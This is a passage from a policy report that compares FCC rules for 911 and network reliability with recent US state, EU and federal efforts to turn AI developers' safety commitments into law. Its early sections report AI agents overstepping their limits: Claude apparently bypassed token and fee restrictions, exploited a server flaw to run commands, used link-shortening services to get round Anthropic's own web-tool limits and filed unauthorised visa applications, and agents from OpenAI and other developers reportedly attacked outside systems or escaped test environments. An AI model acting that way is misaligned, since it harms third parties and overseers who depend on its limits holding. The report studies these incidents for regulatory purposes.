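A carrier can calculate user-minutes from its own records within an hour or two, and the figures are roughly comparable across carriers. Carriers also rarely need to debate whether a dead telephone line is a failure. No single AI measure has all these advantages.

**People affected** is the most direct translation. It works well for leaks of personal data or faults in a popular product, but badly for the dangers that frontier commitments mainly address. An hour-long chatbot outage could affect millions of people without endangering any of them. If a model helped one user make a pathogen, only that user would count as affected until the attack.

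**Money lost** can be used to compare very different events, but it takes time to calculate. If a model breaks into another company's systems, the victim has to work out the cost, which may take weeks. California's $1 billion threshold is far too high for routine reporting. Even a $10,000 threshold might have missed the visa applications, since the State Department processed none of them.

**Severity of unauthorised access** fits the incidents of 2026 much better. A regulator could use a scale such as this one:

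- **Attempt:** the model tries to reach an outside system, and a control stops it.
- **Misuse:** it uses a public part of the system in a way that nobody authorised.
- **Bypass:** it gets past a password, payment or other restriction.
- **Intrusion:** it runs commands on the system or copies confidential data.
- **Control:** it keeps its access after the task ends or spreads to other systems.

A developer could usually use its own logs to place an event on this scale within a day or so. The visa applications would count as misuse. Anthropic's October report also includes cases of bypass, where Claude reached data that required a token or fee, and intrusion, where it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.

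The scale has problems too. Anthropic considered its October cases much less severe than the four it had disclosed earlier, but the scale would label the server cases intrusions, along with some far worse events. In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits that Anthropic, rather than an outsider, had placed on Claude's web tool. The scale also doesn't cover a user who obtains dangerous biological advice without accessing anyone else's computer.

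A regulator could add a measure of time, as the FCC did by multiplying users by minutes. The most informative measure might be the time between an event and its discovery. Anthropic took more than four months to discover the visa application from May, and about seven months to find one of its four earlier incidents. Wheatley reports that OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked another company only when that company told it several weeks later. A 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery does little to shorten these delays.

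Near misses are more common than harmful incidents, so they could support the kind of trend analysis that ATIS does. But the count depends heavily on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for its July disclosure and missed a fourth case. It later extended the search to roughly 481 million records and found no others as severe. If a regulator ranked developers by near misses, the developer that searched least carefully would often rank best. US aviation avoids much of this problem by letting pilots report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them.

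The best substitute is probably a short set of triggers, like telecom's. A developer could have to report any bypass or worse within a few days, any theft of model weights even if no one was hurt, and any serious injury or large loss. Near misses and lesser misuse could go to a confidential exchange such as the Forum or SAFE. The developer would then report the visa applications to the exchange but not to the regulator, unless the government decided that any unauthorised dealing with a public agency was serious enough to report.

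FCC staff count which practices come up most often in the final reports. Even with good triggers, an AI regulator could not do the same, because each developer would cite its own framework.

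## What led the FCC to turn voluntary practices into rules?

The FCC has rarely turned a council's practices into rules. The clearest case is the 2013 emergency-call certification, which followed a windstorm that cut off 911 service in places where carriers had neglected well-known advice. The FCC tried to do something similar for backup power in 2007 but failed. In 2016 it accepted an industry promise on wireless service during disasters, which it replaced with a rule in 2022. After the 2024 AT&T outage, it only sent a reminder. All of these decisions followed serious failures, so a serious failure alone is not enough to produce a rule.

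### The reminder and the storm

FCC staff issued the reminder of 6 June 2012 after a series of 911 outages caused by a lack of physically separate routes. Carriers are supposed to send emergency calls and callers' location data over separate routes so that one broken cable does not stop them all. The FCC (2012) said that existing practices could have prevented most of the major outages of this kind. In one recent case, location data entered a carrier's network at two points and the carrier had two databases to handle it, but all the paths shared a single weak point. Its failure affected call centres across a large region.

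The notice drew attention to three practices:

- Practice 0566: consider placing 911 circuits on separate routes and keeping them there.
- Practice 0575: keep duplicate databases of callers' locations in different places.
- Practice 0532: periodically audit whether circuits are as separate as the network's design requires.

The audits matter because circuits placed on separate routes do not always stay separate. In a test it reported in 2006, ATIS set up ten pairs of circuits on separate routes, and a year later only four pairs were still separate. A carrier that designs its network well but never audits it can lose this protection without knowing.

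On 29 June, 23 days after the reminder, a fast-moving line of windstorms called a derecho crossed the country from Iowa to the mid-Atlantic coast and killed 22 people. Carriers usually have days to prepare for a hurricane. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, they had about two hours between this storm's start in the Ohio Valley and its arrival in Washington.

The FCC's *Impact of the June 2012 Derecho on Communications Networks and Services* (2013) found that 77 emergency-call centres, serving more than 3.6 million people in six states, lost at least part of their connection. Some could still answer calls but could not see where callers were. Seventeen centres in three states lost service completely, which left more than 2 million people unable to reach 911. In Fairfax County, Virginia, the outage lasted seven hours and kept about 1,900 calls from getting through.

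### What the inquiry found

FCC staff reviewed more than 500 outage reports and interviewed eight communications companies and 28 call centres. They found that most of the 911 failures were avoidable and listed five practices that carriers had missed. Four were about backup power and included running generators regularly and making sure that one generator does not depend on another. The fifth was practice 0532, on auditing circuits.

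The most damaging failures were at Verizon's offices in Arlington and Fairfax, in northern Virginia, where the mains power went out and backup generators failed. In July, Verizon told local officials that the Arlington generators had worked in a test a few days before the storm. Virginia's utility regulator then read Verizon's maintenance logs and found that the generator that failed in the storm had also failed to start in the test. A Verizon spokesman said the earlier statement reflected what the company knew at the time. Even if that is true, the company's public account of its own safeguards was wrong until an outsider checked the records.

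The inquiry is strong evidence that carriers had not followed the written practices, but weaker evidence that they had ignored the FCC's reminders. No carrier could audit and reroute a large network in the 23 days between the later reminder and the storm, so the March 2010 reminder is a fairer test. Carriers had more than two years to act on it, yet the storm exposed 911 circuits that were still not properly separated. However, both reminders were mainly about separate routes, and much of the trouble in Virginia began with generator failures.

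The storm also let the FCC compare carriers that had adopted a recommendation with carriers that had not, which it can seldom do. In 2011, at the FCC's urging, ATIS had published advice on a fault that can take a call centre's lines out of service when many people call at once. Two carriers had followed only some of the advice or none of it, and the fault reduced 911 service at three centres in three states. The FCC reported that carriers that had followed all of it did better. Three call centres are a small sample, and a good plan could still be carried out badly. In Montgomery County, Maryland, Verizon's plan prevented the fault, but it then left four 911 lines out of service for several days after the storm.

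### The case for a rule

The FCC proposed several possible rules in March 2013 and adopted its order on 12 December by a 3–2 vote. It concluded that a purely voluntary approach had not worked well enough for 911. It kept the voluntary practices and outage reports for everyday communications.

The carriers had made four main arguments against a rule, and the FCC answered each of them.

The carriers argued, among other things, that they already took reliability seriously. They had said the same in 2011, when the FCC asked about the resilience of their networks. Verizon said its networks had "significant redundancy", and USTelecom said its members had voluntarily spent hundreds of millions of dollars preparing for disasters. The storm came a year later, and much of the FCC's case for rules rested on the difference between those assurances and how the networks performed.

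Carriers also argued that competition gave them enough reason to follow best practices. The FCC accepted that this might be true of services sold to ordinary customers. But most 911 call centres have little choice of supplier, and they usually cannot see whether a supplier tests its generators or audits its circuits. This is probably the FCC's best argument, and it explains why a regulator might trust the market for telephone service in general but still want a rule for 911.

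The FCC next answered the argument that the storm had exposed the faults of a few companies in one region. It said that carriers had filed nearly 6,000 reports of disrupted 911 service since 2004, that 81% of those outages had occurred outside the six states, and that it saw no sign the region had more than its share. By population, the six states did have somewhat more than their share, with about 14% of Americans and 19% of the outages. But most of the outages were elsewhere, and the avoidable failures in the storm involved four of the country's largest 911 suppliers.

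Finally, carriers said they had fixed the problems and pointed to their better performance in Hurricane Sandy that October. The FCC noted that forecasters had predicted Sandy. Verizon began its emergency plan four days before landfall, which it could not have done in June.

Tom Wheeler, who had just become chairman, described regulation as a see-saw. He said the FCC could do less when companies solved a problem themselves, but if they did not, "we must be willing to pivot rapidly to a regulatory response". Six months later he offered telecom companies a voluntary approach to cyber security. This was consistent with his earlier position, because he could point to no failure in cyber security like the one of June 2012.

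### Certify or explain

The FCC considered and rejected four stricter or looser designs:

- **Reports alone.** Carriers would have told the FCC how far they complied with the practices. The FCC had collected reports on 911 networks in 2009 and found them too general to be of much use. A report also would not oblige a carrier to repair anything.
- **Fixed standards.** The FCC would have set the same engineering requirements for everyone. It decided that these might not suit every network and could soon be out of date.
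- **Routine inspections.** FCC staff would have visited sites and reviewed compliance. The FCC thought this would cost too much, and kept inspections for cases in which a certification or an outage raised serious doubts.
- **Standards based on risk.** The National Emergency Number Association, which represents people who run 911 services, wanted stricter requirements for the most critical equipment. The FCC expected these to be hard to enforce and feared that carriers would invest less in rural areas with a low risk rating.

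It chose instead to require "reasonable measures" in three areas, and to let carriers show each year that they were taking them.

| Area | What a carrier certifies |
|---|---|
| 911 circuits | It has audited and labelled the circuits within the year and removed any single point of failure |
| Backup power | Its offices that directly serve call centres can run for 24 hours without mains power, or 72 hours if they contain the switch that decides which centre gets each call |
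| Monitoring | The links that tell engineers about faults follow separate routes, and it has audited them within the year |

A carrier that certifies everything in an area has met its duty there, as long as the certification is accurate. If it can't, it may explain why its alternative measures are reasonable for the particular office or call centre, or why a requirement does not apply. FCC staff look more closely at these explanations and can order repairs if they find an alternative inadequate. Every carrier must still audit and label its 911 circuits, but it has some flexibility in how it fixes the problems it finds.

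A senior officer must sign the certification under penalty of perjury. AT&T asked the FCC to let lower-level directors sign, since they would know more about local audits. The FCC refused because it wanted the signature of someone who controls the budget for the whole 911 network. The officer must also attest that the company has internal controls to bring problems to the officer's attention. The company must keep its supporting records for two years.

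The certification is still a company's statement about itself. It improves on a voluntary practice because the company must check, must report what it finds to the FCC, and can be punished for lying. Under the earlier system, Verizon had no duty to tell the FCC that a generator at one of its offices had failed a test. After 2013, an officer who certified that office's backup power without asking about the test would have taken a personal risk.

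### The two dissents

Ajit Pai and Michael O'Rielly, the two Republican commissioners, voted against the order, but neither defended the existing arrangement. Pai wrote that the storm had "revealed a flaw in this voluntary scheme". Some carriers had claimed to follow the practices but had not done so consistently, and the FCC had little power to act because they had never formally made that claim to it. Pai would have supported a rule requiring carriers to certify whether they followed the practices, along with an industry-wide audit of critical 911 circuits. Call centres could then have used the certifications to demand improvements, and the FCC could have punished carriers for false ones.

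Pai objected mainly that the majority had gone well beyond this. He argued that a duty to take "reasonable measures" would let the FCC fine carriers for failing to do whatever it later decided was reasonable, and that FCC staff, who had never built a network, could order a company to redesign its own. He also argued that Congress had given the FCC only a supporting role in 911, working with public safety organisations and the industry on best practices. In his view, the call centres and the states that oversee them should take the lead.

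The point about discretion is partly right. A carrier that relied on an alternative to the measures the FCC had listed could not be sure in advance that staff would accept it, though it could avoid this uncertainty by certifying every listed item instead. But Pai's own proposal depended on call centres putting pressure on their suppliers, and a centre with only one possible supplier can apply little pressure.

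Pai also pointed out that the rule was stricter than the practice it was based on. Practice 0532 advises carriers to audit "periodically", and companies were doing so every two or three years. In March the FCC had itself suggested audits every two years, but it then required them every year. The engineering evidence supports the majority's decision to require yearly audits. If six of ten pairs of circuits can lose their separation within a year, as in the ATIS test, a carrier that waits three years may find the problem long after it began.

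Whether the benefits justified the cost was a closer question than the majority's figures suggested. The FCC put the total cost at about $9 million a year for the whole industry, including $6.4 million for audits. It put the benefit at no less than $9.1 million, the value the government placed on saving one life. Pai calculated that the audits alone would cost between $9 million and $22.4 million, and expected call centres, and so taxpayers, to pay for them. If the audits cost $22.4 million and the FCC's figures for the other two areas were right, the rules would have to save about three lives a year to justify their cost. That seems plausible for a service that handles medical emergencies, but it is an assumption. As AT&T objected, the study the FCC relied on was about the benefit of knowing a caller's location.

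O'Rielly argued that after a few clean certifications, the FCC would know which carriers it could trust and should let them apply for a waiver. He also proposed that the rules expire unless the FCC renewed them, but the majority agreed only to review them after five years. FCC staff asked for comments on the rules in June 2018, according to the law firm TLP (2018). Pai was chairman by then, but the annual certification remained in place until 2026. The long delay supports O'Rielly's prediction that a rule with no end date would be hard to revisit.

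### The backup-power rules of 2007

The 2013 order was the FCC's second attempt to make carriers keep backup power. Hurricane Katrina had knocked out power along the Gulf Coast in August 2005, and many telephone offices and cell sites failed when their batteries or fuel ran out. The FCC set up a panel to study the failures, and the panel recommended that the FCC *encourage* NRIC practice 5204, which was for companies to make sure they had emergency power for critical services.

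In May 2007 the FCC went further and required backup power. The FCC's *Recommendations of the Independent Panel Reviewing the Impact of Hurricane Katrina* (2007) requires at least 24 hours of it in central offices and eight hours at cell sites and other remote equipment. The smaller carriers were exempt. The voluntary practice hadn't specified a number of hours, so the FCC set minimums, reasoning that without them a company could comply with a single minute of power.

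That reasoning is sound, but a regulator still has much drafting to do when it turns advice into law. The practice called for power to "maintain critical communications services" and for generators on site "when appropriate". The rule applied to almost everything that normally ran on mains power, including some 200,000 cell sites, many on rooftops or other people's land. Carriers protested that they could not always fit batteries there. In October the FCC added exemptions for sites where the law, safety or a private agreement prevented compliance, and let carriers submit other plans for covering the same area. In return, carriers had to send the FCC an inventory of all their sites.

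The wireless trade association CTIA, Sprint Nextel and a paging company challenged the rule in court, arguing that the FCC had no authority to make it, had not given proper notice and had acted arbitrarily. The D.C. Circuit suspended the rule in February 2008. In *CTIA* (2008), decided that July, the court declined to decide any of these arguments, because the FCC had delayed the whole rule until the White House budget office approved the inventory and had not yet requested that approval. One judge, Judith Rogers, agreed with the result but criticised the FCC for holding up "potentially life-saving regulations" without a good reason.

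The budget office then rejected the inventory. According to the Benton Institute's *Regulators hang up on cell tower backup rules*, the office found that the FCC had not sought public comment, shown that the information would be useful, or shown that it had enough staff to read it. The industry expected to produce hundreds of thousands of pages. RCR Wireless reported that the FCC could have overridden the decision but chose not to, and said it would write a new rule. The court struck out the old rule in July 2009.

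The FCC lost because it wrote a broad rule with little warning and then tied the rule to its paperwork. It lost even though the harm was far worse than in 2012 and a written practice already existed. Party politics does not explain the failure, since Republicans held the majority at the FCC that adopted the rule, and its two Democrats wanted to require more of carriers, according to RCR Wireless' *Regs from Katrina aftermath fall short, Dems at FCC charge*.

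The FCC avoided both mistakes in 2013. Its proposal that March, *Improving 9-1-1 Reliability* (2013), set out the possible rules for comment, from certification to binding standards. The final order covered a limited number of telephone offices and left out cell sites. Under the order, the duty to take reasonable measures would begin whether or not the budget office had approved the forms. The order kept the 24-hour minimum from 2007 for central offices, but only for those that served 911.

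### The wireless framework of 2016

Cell sites remained under voluntary arrangements. In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy knocked out about a quarter of the cell sites across parts of ten states. The following year, the FCC proposed that wireless companies publish daily during disasters the share of their cell sites that were working, which would have let customers compare carriers.

In April 2016 AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile, US Cellular and Verizon offered an alternative, the Wireless Network Resiliency Cooperative Framework. They promised to let one another's customers use their networks during disasters where they could, to lend each other equipment, to plan with local governments, to help customers prepare, and to improve public information about outages. The FCC accepted the offer that December and dropped its proposal.

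A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the FCC's oversight of the framework because the FCC had set no specific, measurable objectives for it and had no proper plan to monitor the results. The GAO's complaint was that the FCC could not have known whether the framework had failed, though the GAO did not find that it had. The FCC had given up a rule that would have produced comparable figures for each company and had accepted promises instead, without anyone arranging to measure the results.

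After Hurricane Michael in October 2018, some people in the Florida Panhandle had no wireless service for more than a week. FCC staff blamed this partly on inadequate arrangements for customers to use other carriers' networks, and on poor coordination between wireless companies, power crews and local governments. The voluntary framework covered both subjects. The companies might have done worse without it, but it had not solved either problem.

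In 2022, after Hurricane Ida, the FCC made the framework compulsory for all mobile carriers that run their own networks. It also required them to test their roaming arrangements and to report on their performance when it asks. The commission then had two Democrats and two Republicans, so the rule needed support from both parties. That support was easier to get because the largest carriers had been promising to do most of these things for six years.

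The industry has often warned that voluntary commitments can turn into mandates, and this one did. But the companies also benefited from making the commitment, because they avoided the 2013 proposal and the eventual mandate followed a text they had written.

### The rewrite of June 2026

By the 2020s, states were replacing the 911 network's old telephone switches with internet technology known as next-generation 911, which can carry text, pictures and video and reroute calls automatically. It also collects calls from large areas and sends them long distances through several companies' equipment, so a single fault can affect whole states.

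The 2013 rules did not cover all of these companies. In *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026), adopted on 25 June, the FCC said that major outages across several states had become more common and that too many had begun in parts of the network outside the rules. It listed recent failures in six states, from Pennsylvania in July 2025 to Montana in March 2026. Some followed a single cut in a fibre cable, the kind of weakness FCC staff had warned about in 2010 and 2012. Other companies were probably already covered, because the 2013 rules applied to anything that did the same job as the old equipment, but many had not realised it.

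The order extends the rules to companies that run the new emergency networks, locate callers, gather 911 traffic from several carriers, transport it in bulk, or convert it between old and new formats. It updates the three areas from the 2013 rules to suit internet technology. For example, "backup power" becomes "operational integrity". State and local 911 authorities will also be able to see the certifications in confidence, which gives customers some of the information Pai had wanted them to have.

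At the same time, the FCC ended the annual certification. After an 18-month transition, each company will file once, and again only if something material changes. It will certify its network state by state and no longer submit detailed data on thousands of separate sites. The FCC said this would cut paperwork and free money for the networks, and cited President Trump's order on deregulation. The FCC (2026) announced that all three commissioners, including the Democrat, Anna Gomez, had voted in favor.

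Wider coverage is easy to justify, because a rule is of little use if it doesn't cover the equipment that fails. The change to the certification is harder to justify. Companies can be expected to notice when they replace a data centre or hire a new supplier, but they may not notice when a contractor moves a circuit onto the same cable as its backup, which is how the protection in ATIS's test could disappear within a year. Signing each year gave a senior officer a reason to ask about such changes. Automatic rerouting will make some of these lapses less dangerous, and the FCC can still investigate, but the FCC will more often learn of a lapse from an outage.

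The order's evidence on whether the 2013 rules worked is also mixed. If the worst recent outages began mainly in equipment outside the rules, the rules may have protected the equipment they covered. But the uncovered equipment was also newer, busier and more centralised, and could have failed more often for those reasons alone.

### What the cases have in common

Four conditions recur in the cases where the FCC made a lasting rule. The public could see the harm. A written practice or industry promise already described what would have prevented or reduced it. The FCC had a good claim to legal authority over the part of the network involved. And a majority of commissioners was willing to vote for a rule.

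The written practice made it easier for the FCC to justify a rule. After the 2012 storm, carriers could hardly argue that testing a generator was unreasonable, because their own engineers had helped write the advice. The FCC could also say that it was enforcing the industry's judgement rather than its own. But the backup-power rule shows that the FCC had more to defend the further it moved from the text that companies had agreed to.

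The cases provide less evidence about legal authority than about the other conditions. No court ruled on whether the FCC could require backup power at every cell site. The FCC's legal position was stronger on 911, because Congress has passed several laws on emergency calling in addition to giving the agency a general duty to promote "safety of life and property". This is one reason the 2013 rules cover only the emergency network.

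The AT&T outage of February 2024 appears to meet most of these conditions, yet it produced only the reminder of that November.

| Condition | 911 failures of 2012 | AT&T outage of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | More than 2 million people could not reach 911 | A national outage stopped more than 25,000 calls to 911 |
| Existing practice | Yes, on generators and audits | Largely, but none expressly required peer review of changes |
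| Legal authority | Specific laws on 911 | Mainly the general duty to promote safety |
| Majority at the FCC | Yes, by one vote | Democrats had one until January 2025 |
| Result | A rule after 17 months | A reminder after nine months |

The harm was at least as visible in 2024, though it lasted hours, while some of the 2012 failures lasted days. But the relevant practices were less suited to becoming rules. An inspector can look at a generator's test log or trace a cable, and the FCC could turn both into items on a form. In 2024, AT&T employees skipped the company's written procedures, and requiring AT&T to certify that it followed the closest council practices might have changed nothing.

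A rule to prevent another outage like this one would also have had to reach much further than the 2013 order, which deliberately left out networks that only originate 911 calls, such as AT&T's wireless network. The FCC would have needed to regulate how carriers make routine changes to their main commercial networks. Carriers would have fought that harder than a rule about a limited number of telephone offices, and would have had a better chance of winning in court.

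Time may have mattered as much as any of this. FCC staff can issue a reminder themselves, while a rule needs a proposal, a comment period and a vote by the commissioners. If the FCC had moved at the pace of 2012 and 2013, it would have adopted a rule on outages like AT&T's in about August 2025. When staff sent the reminder on 20 November 2024, Donald Trump had already won the presidential election, and the majority that might have voted for a rule had two months left.

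## What is turning AI safety commitments into law?

Three US states have made parts of the companies' safety frameworks compulsory: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Their laws mainly require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and let the developer decide most of what it contains. The European Union requires developers to reduce serious risks, and treats its voluntary code as one way to comply. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, but its members had made three major proposals by early December 2026.

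The FCC made its emergency-call rules after a storm showed which practices carriers were neglecting. California had no comparable disaster to learn from and acted on forecasts about AI, which is probably one reason its law requires disclosure rather than particular safeguards.

### California's second attempt

State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, passed the California Assembly in August 2024 by 49 votes to 15. Wiener said in a statement from his office that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". Its testing requirements did that, but the bill also went well beyond those commitments. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits, and created a state board to issue guidance. A developer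 whose model caused harm could have had to pay up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or about $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, but objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic uses and overlooked smaller ones that might be as dangerous. He also wanted a law based more firmly on evidence, and asked a group of experts for a report. They published it in June 2025, and Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed many of its recommendations. When Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) described it as "responsive" to the report.

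Legislators weakened SB 53 in its final weeks to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so a developer does not have to report a theft of model weights unless it leads to someone being hurt.

Trade groups still objected that the law's main duties depended on a company's revenue, even though a small company can build a dangerous model. This is a real gap, and the governor's experts had also pointed it out. The groups' complaint that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine is weaker, because that is the maximum and the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

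### Which promises became duties

The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws and policies, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains such a model must report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about each new model, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also have a safety framework. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the developer:

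- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests models against them
- chooses safeguards and decides whether they are adequate before release
- uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- protects unreleased model weights from theft
- responds to critical safety incidents
- manages risks from its own internal use of a model

Companies' voluntary frameworks already covered most of these subjects, but the law omits the promise to stop that the Seoul signatories made in 2024. A developer must describe how its risk assessments affect its decision to release a model, but it does not have to promise to withhold the model if the results are bad.

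The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". This gives guidance from a body such as the Frontier Model Forum a small legal role. A developer can still decline the guidance, as a telephone carrier can, but it must publish its general approach.

New York's law ended up similar to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law (Davis Polk, *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*). Legislators adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The final act also does not require outside audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Unlike California's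 law, it creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Illinois then required the audits that the other two had left out. Under the law, developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors must have suitable expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, and the state may publish a list of compliant developers, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Avani Desai's main complaint about the White House Accord was that it did not define auditors' qualifications or independence.

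| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

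Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. Illinois's audits may also have national reach, because it would be hard to verify that a developer follows its framework without examining work that also affects customers in other states.

### Publish, follow or meet a standard

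A legislature can require a company to publish a safety framework, follow the framework it has published, or meet a standard that the state sets. These duties can have very different results. For example, the choice among them can determine whether a developer must have outsiders test a model's ability to help with biological weapons before releasing it.

| What the developer does | Duty to publish | Duty to follow its own framework | State standard that requires the test |
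|---|---|---|---|
| Promises the test, then skips it | Legal, if it does not lie about it | Illegal | Illegal |
| Withdraws the promise openly, then skips the test | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
| Never promises the test | Legal | Legal | Illegal |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and comply with them. The committee noted that the law sets no particular standard for what developers must disclose. They must still describe how they use outside evaluators, but they could apparently say that they use them only when they see fit.

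The law makes withdrawing a promise more awkward. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could apparently drop a promised test, release the model a week later and explain the change after that. But by the day of release it would have to publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved, so it could not easily hide the missing test.

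Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks lets a state enforce their safety promises even if it doesn't know which safeguards work. It also helps employees who report violations. The governor's experts had pointed out that a company could release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who reported this might have no protection. Under SB 53 such a release is illegal, and employees who work on these risks can report it to the attorney general. California has no routine audits, so the attorney general will probably depend heavily on these employees.

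The FCC's 2013 rule was closer to a state standard. A carrier could propose alternatives to some of the listed measures, but it could not escape the duty to protect 911 service by rewriting its own policy.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes the kind of general duty that the three states avoided. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale harms to the public), report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. By default, the Act treats a model as posing such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties have applied since August 2025, whether or not a company has signed the code.

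A signatory can rely on the code to show that it meets the duties. A company that hasn't signed must show the European Commission that it meets them in another adequate way. The FCC similarly lets companies either certify listed measures or explain an alternative. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta, which refused, and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, still have to comply with the Act.

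Signing the code constrains a developer in a way that its own framework does not. The developer cannot change the code on its own, and if it weakens its framework below the code's requirements, it can no longer rely on the code to show compliance. It can leave the code, but its legal duties remain.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The state maximums are far smaller, and the difference grows as a company's turnover rises above €500 million.

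Enforcement has so far consisted mainly of questions. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Both companies had signed the code, so signing does not protect a company from investigation.

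Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the EU could punish a developer for selling a poorly controlled model, but not for one that escapes before release.

### Federal action without a new law

The US government has found ways to stop a model's release without an AI licensing law. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 called for voluntary government access to models before release and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model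 Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice.

The voluntary reviews have an effect similar to licensing, because a developer deciding whether to join knows that the government can take a model off the market by other means. But an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the requirements, and the government has not published its framework for these reviews.

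According to official statements, the White House Accord has almost no legal force. Trump called it morally binding, and the signatories agreed only that codifying it might eventually make sense. Nobody has set a date or named a bill for doing so. The companies' promise to hire auditors by deadlines in December is more precise, but breaking it would not be illegal.

Other laws could indirectly help enforce the promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. California forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have hired a safety auditor could face a penalty there. These laws would probably not help against a company that admitted it had not hired one, because it would not be lying.

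### The three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, had revised the FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy.

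*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three bills it examined would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who would test the models and what models would have to do to pass.

| Proposal | Who checks models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
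| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with liability for a model's unintended actions against others |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws, and the SAFE AI Act is the furthest. The latter would let the government limit how quickly a developer's models gain new capabilities and require the developer to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. No company framework includes binding commitments like these, so this part of the draft would go well beyond writing the industry's existing promises into law.

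The MONITOR Act would partly codify what the government already does. Hashim and colleagues describe its licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. Companies might prefer a licence to the present arrangement if it came with published criteria and deadlines.

None of the three is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If the SAFE AI Act became law in March 2027, officials could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would not start until September 2028, 18 months later.

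### What legislators gave as their reasons

California passed SB 53 mainly because of harms that AI was predicted to cause. The bill's findings refer to concern that advanced AI could cause catastrophes through hacking, biological attacks or loss of control. The committee quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, which said that early measures might prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave too little time to act.

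The legislature also found that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It was complaining about uneven adoption and did not accuse any named developer of breaking its word. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that SB 53 would turn the voluntary commitments into law so that companies competed on equal terms. Wiener was more sceptical in an interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, where he said the industry should not be trusted to make voluntary commitments and attributed this to capitalism rather than to anyone's bad character.

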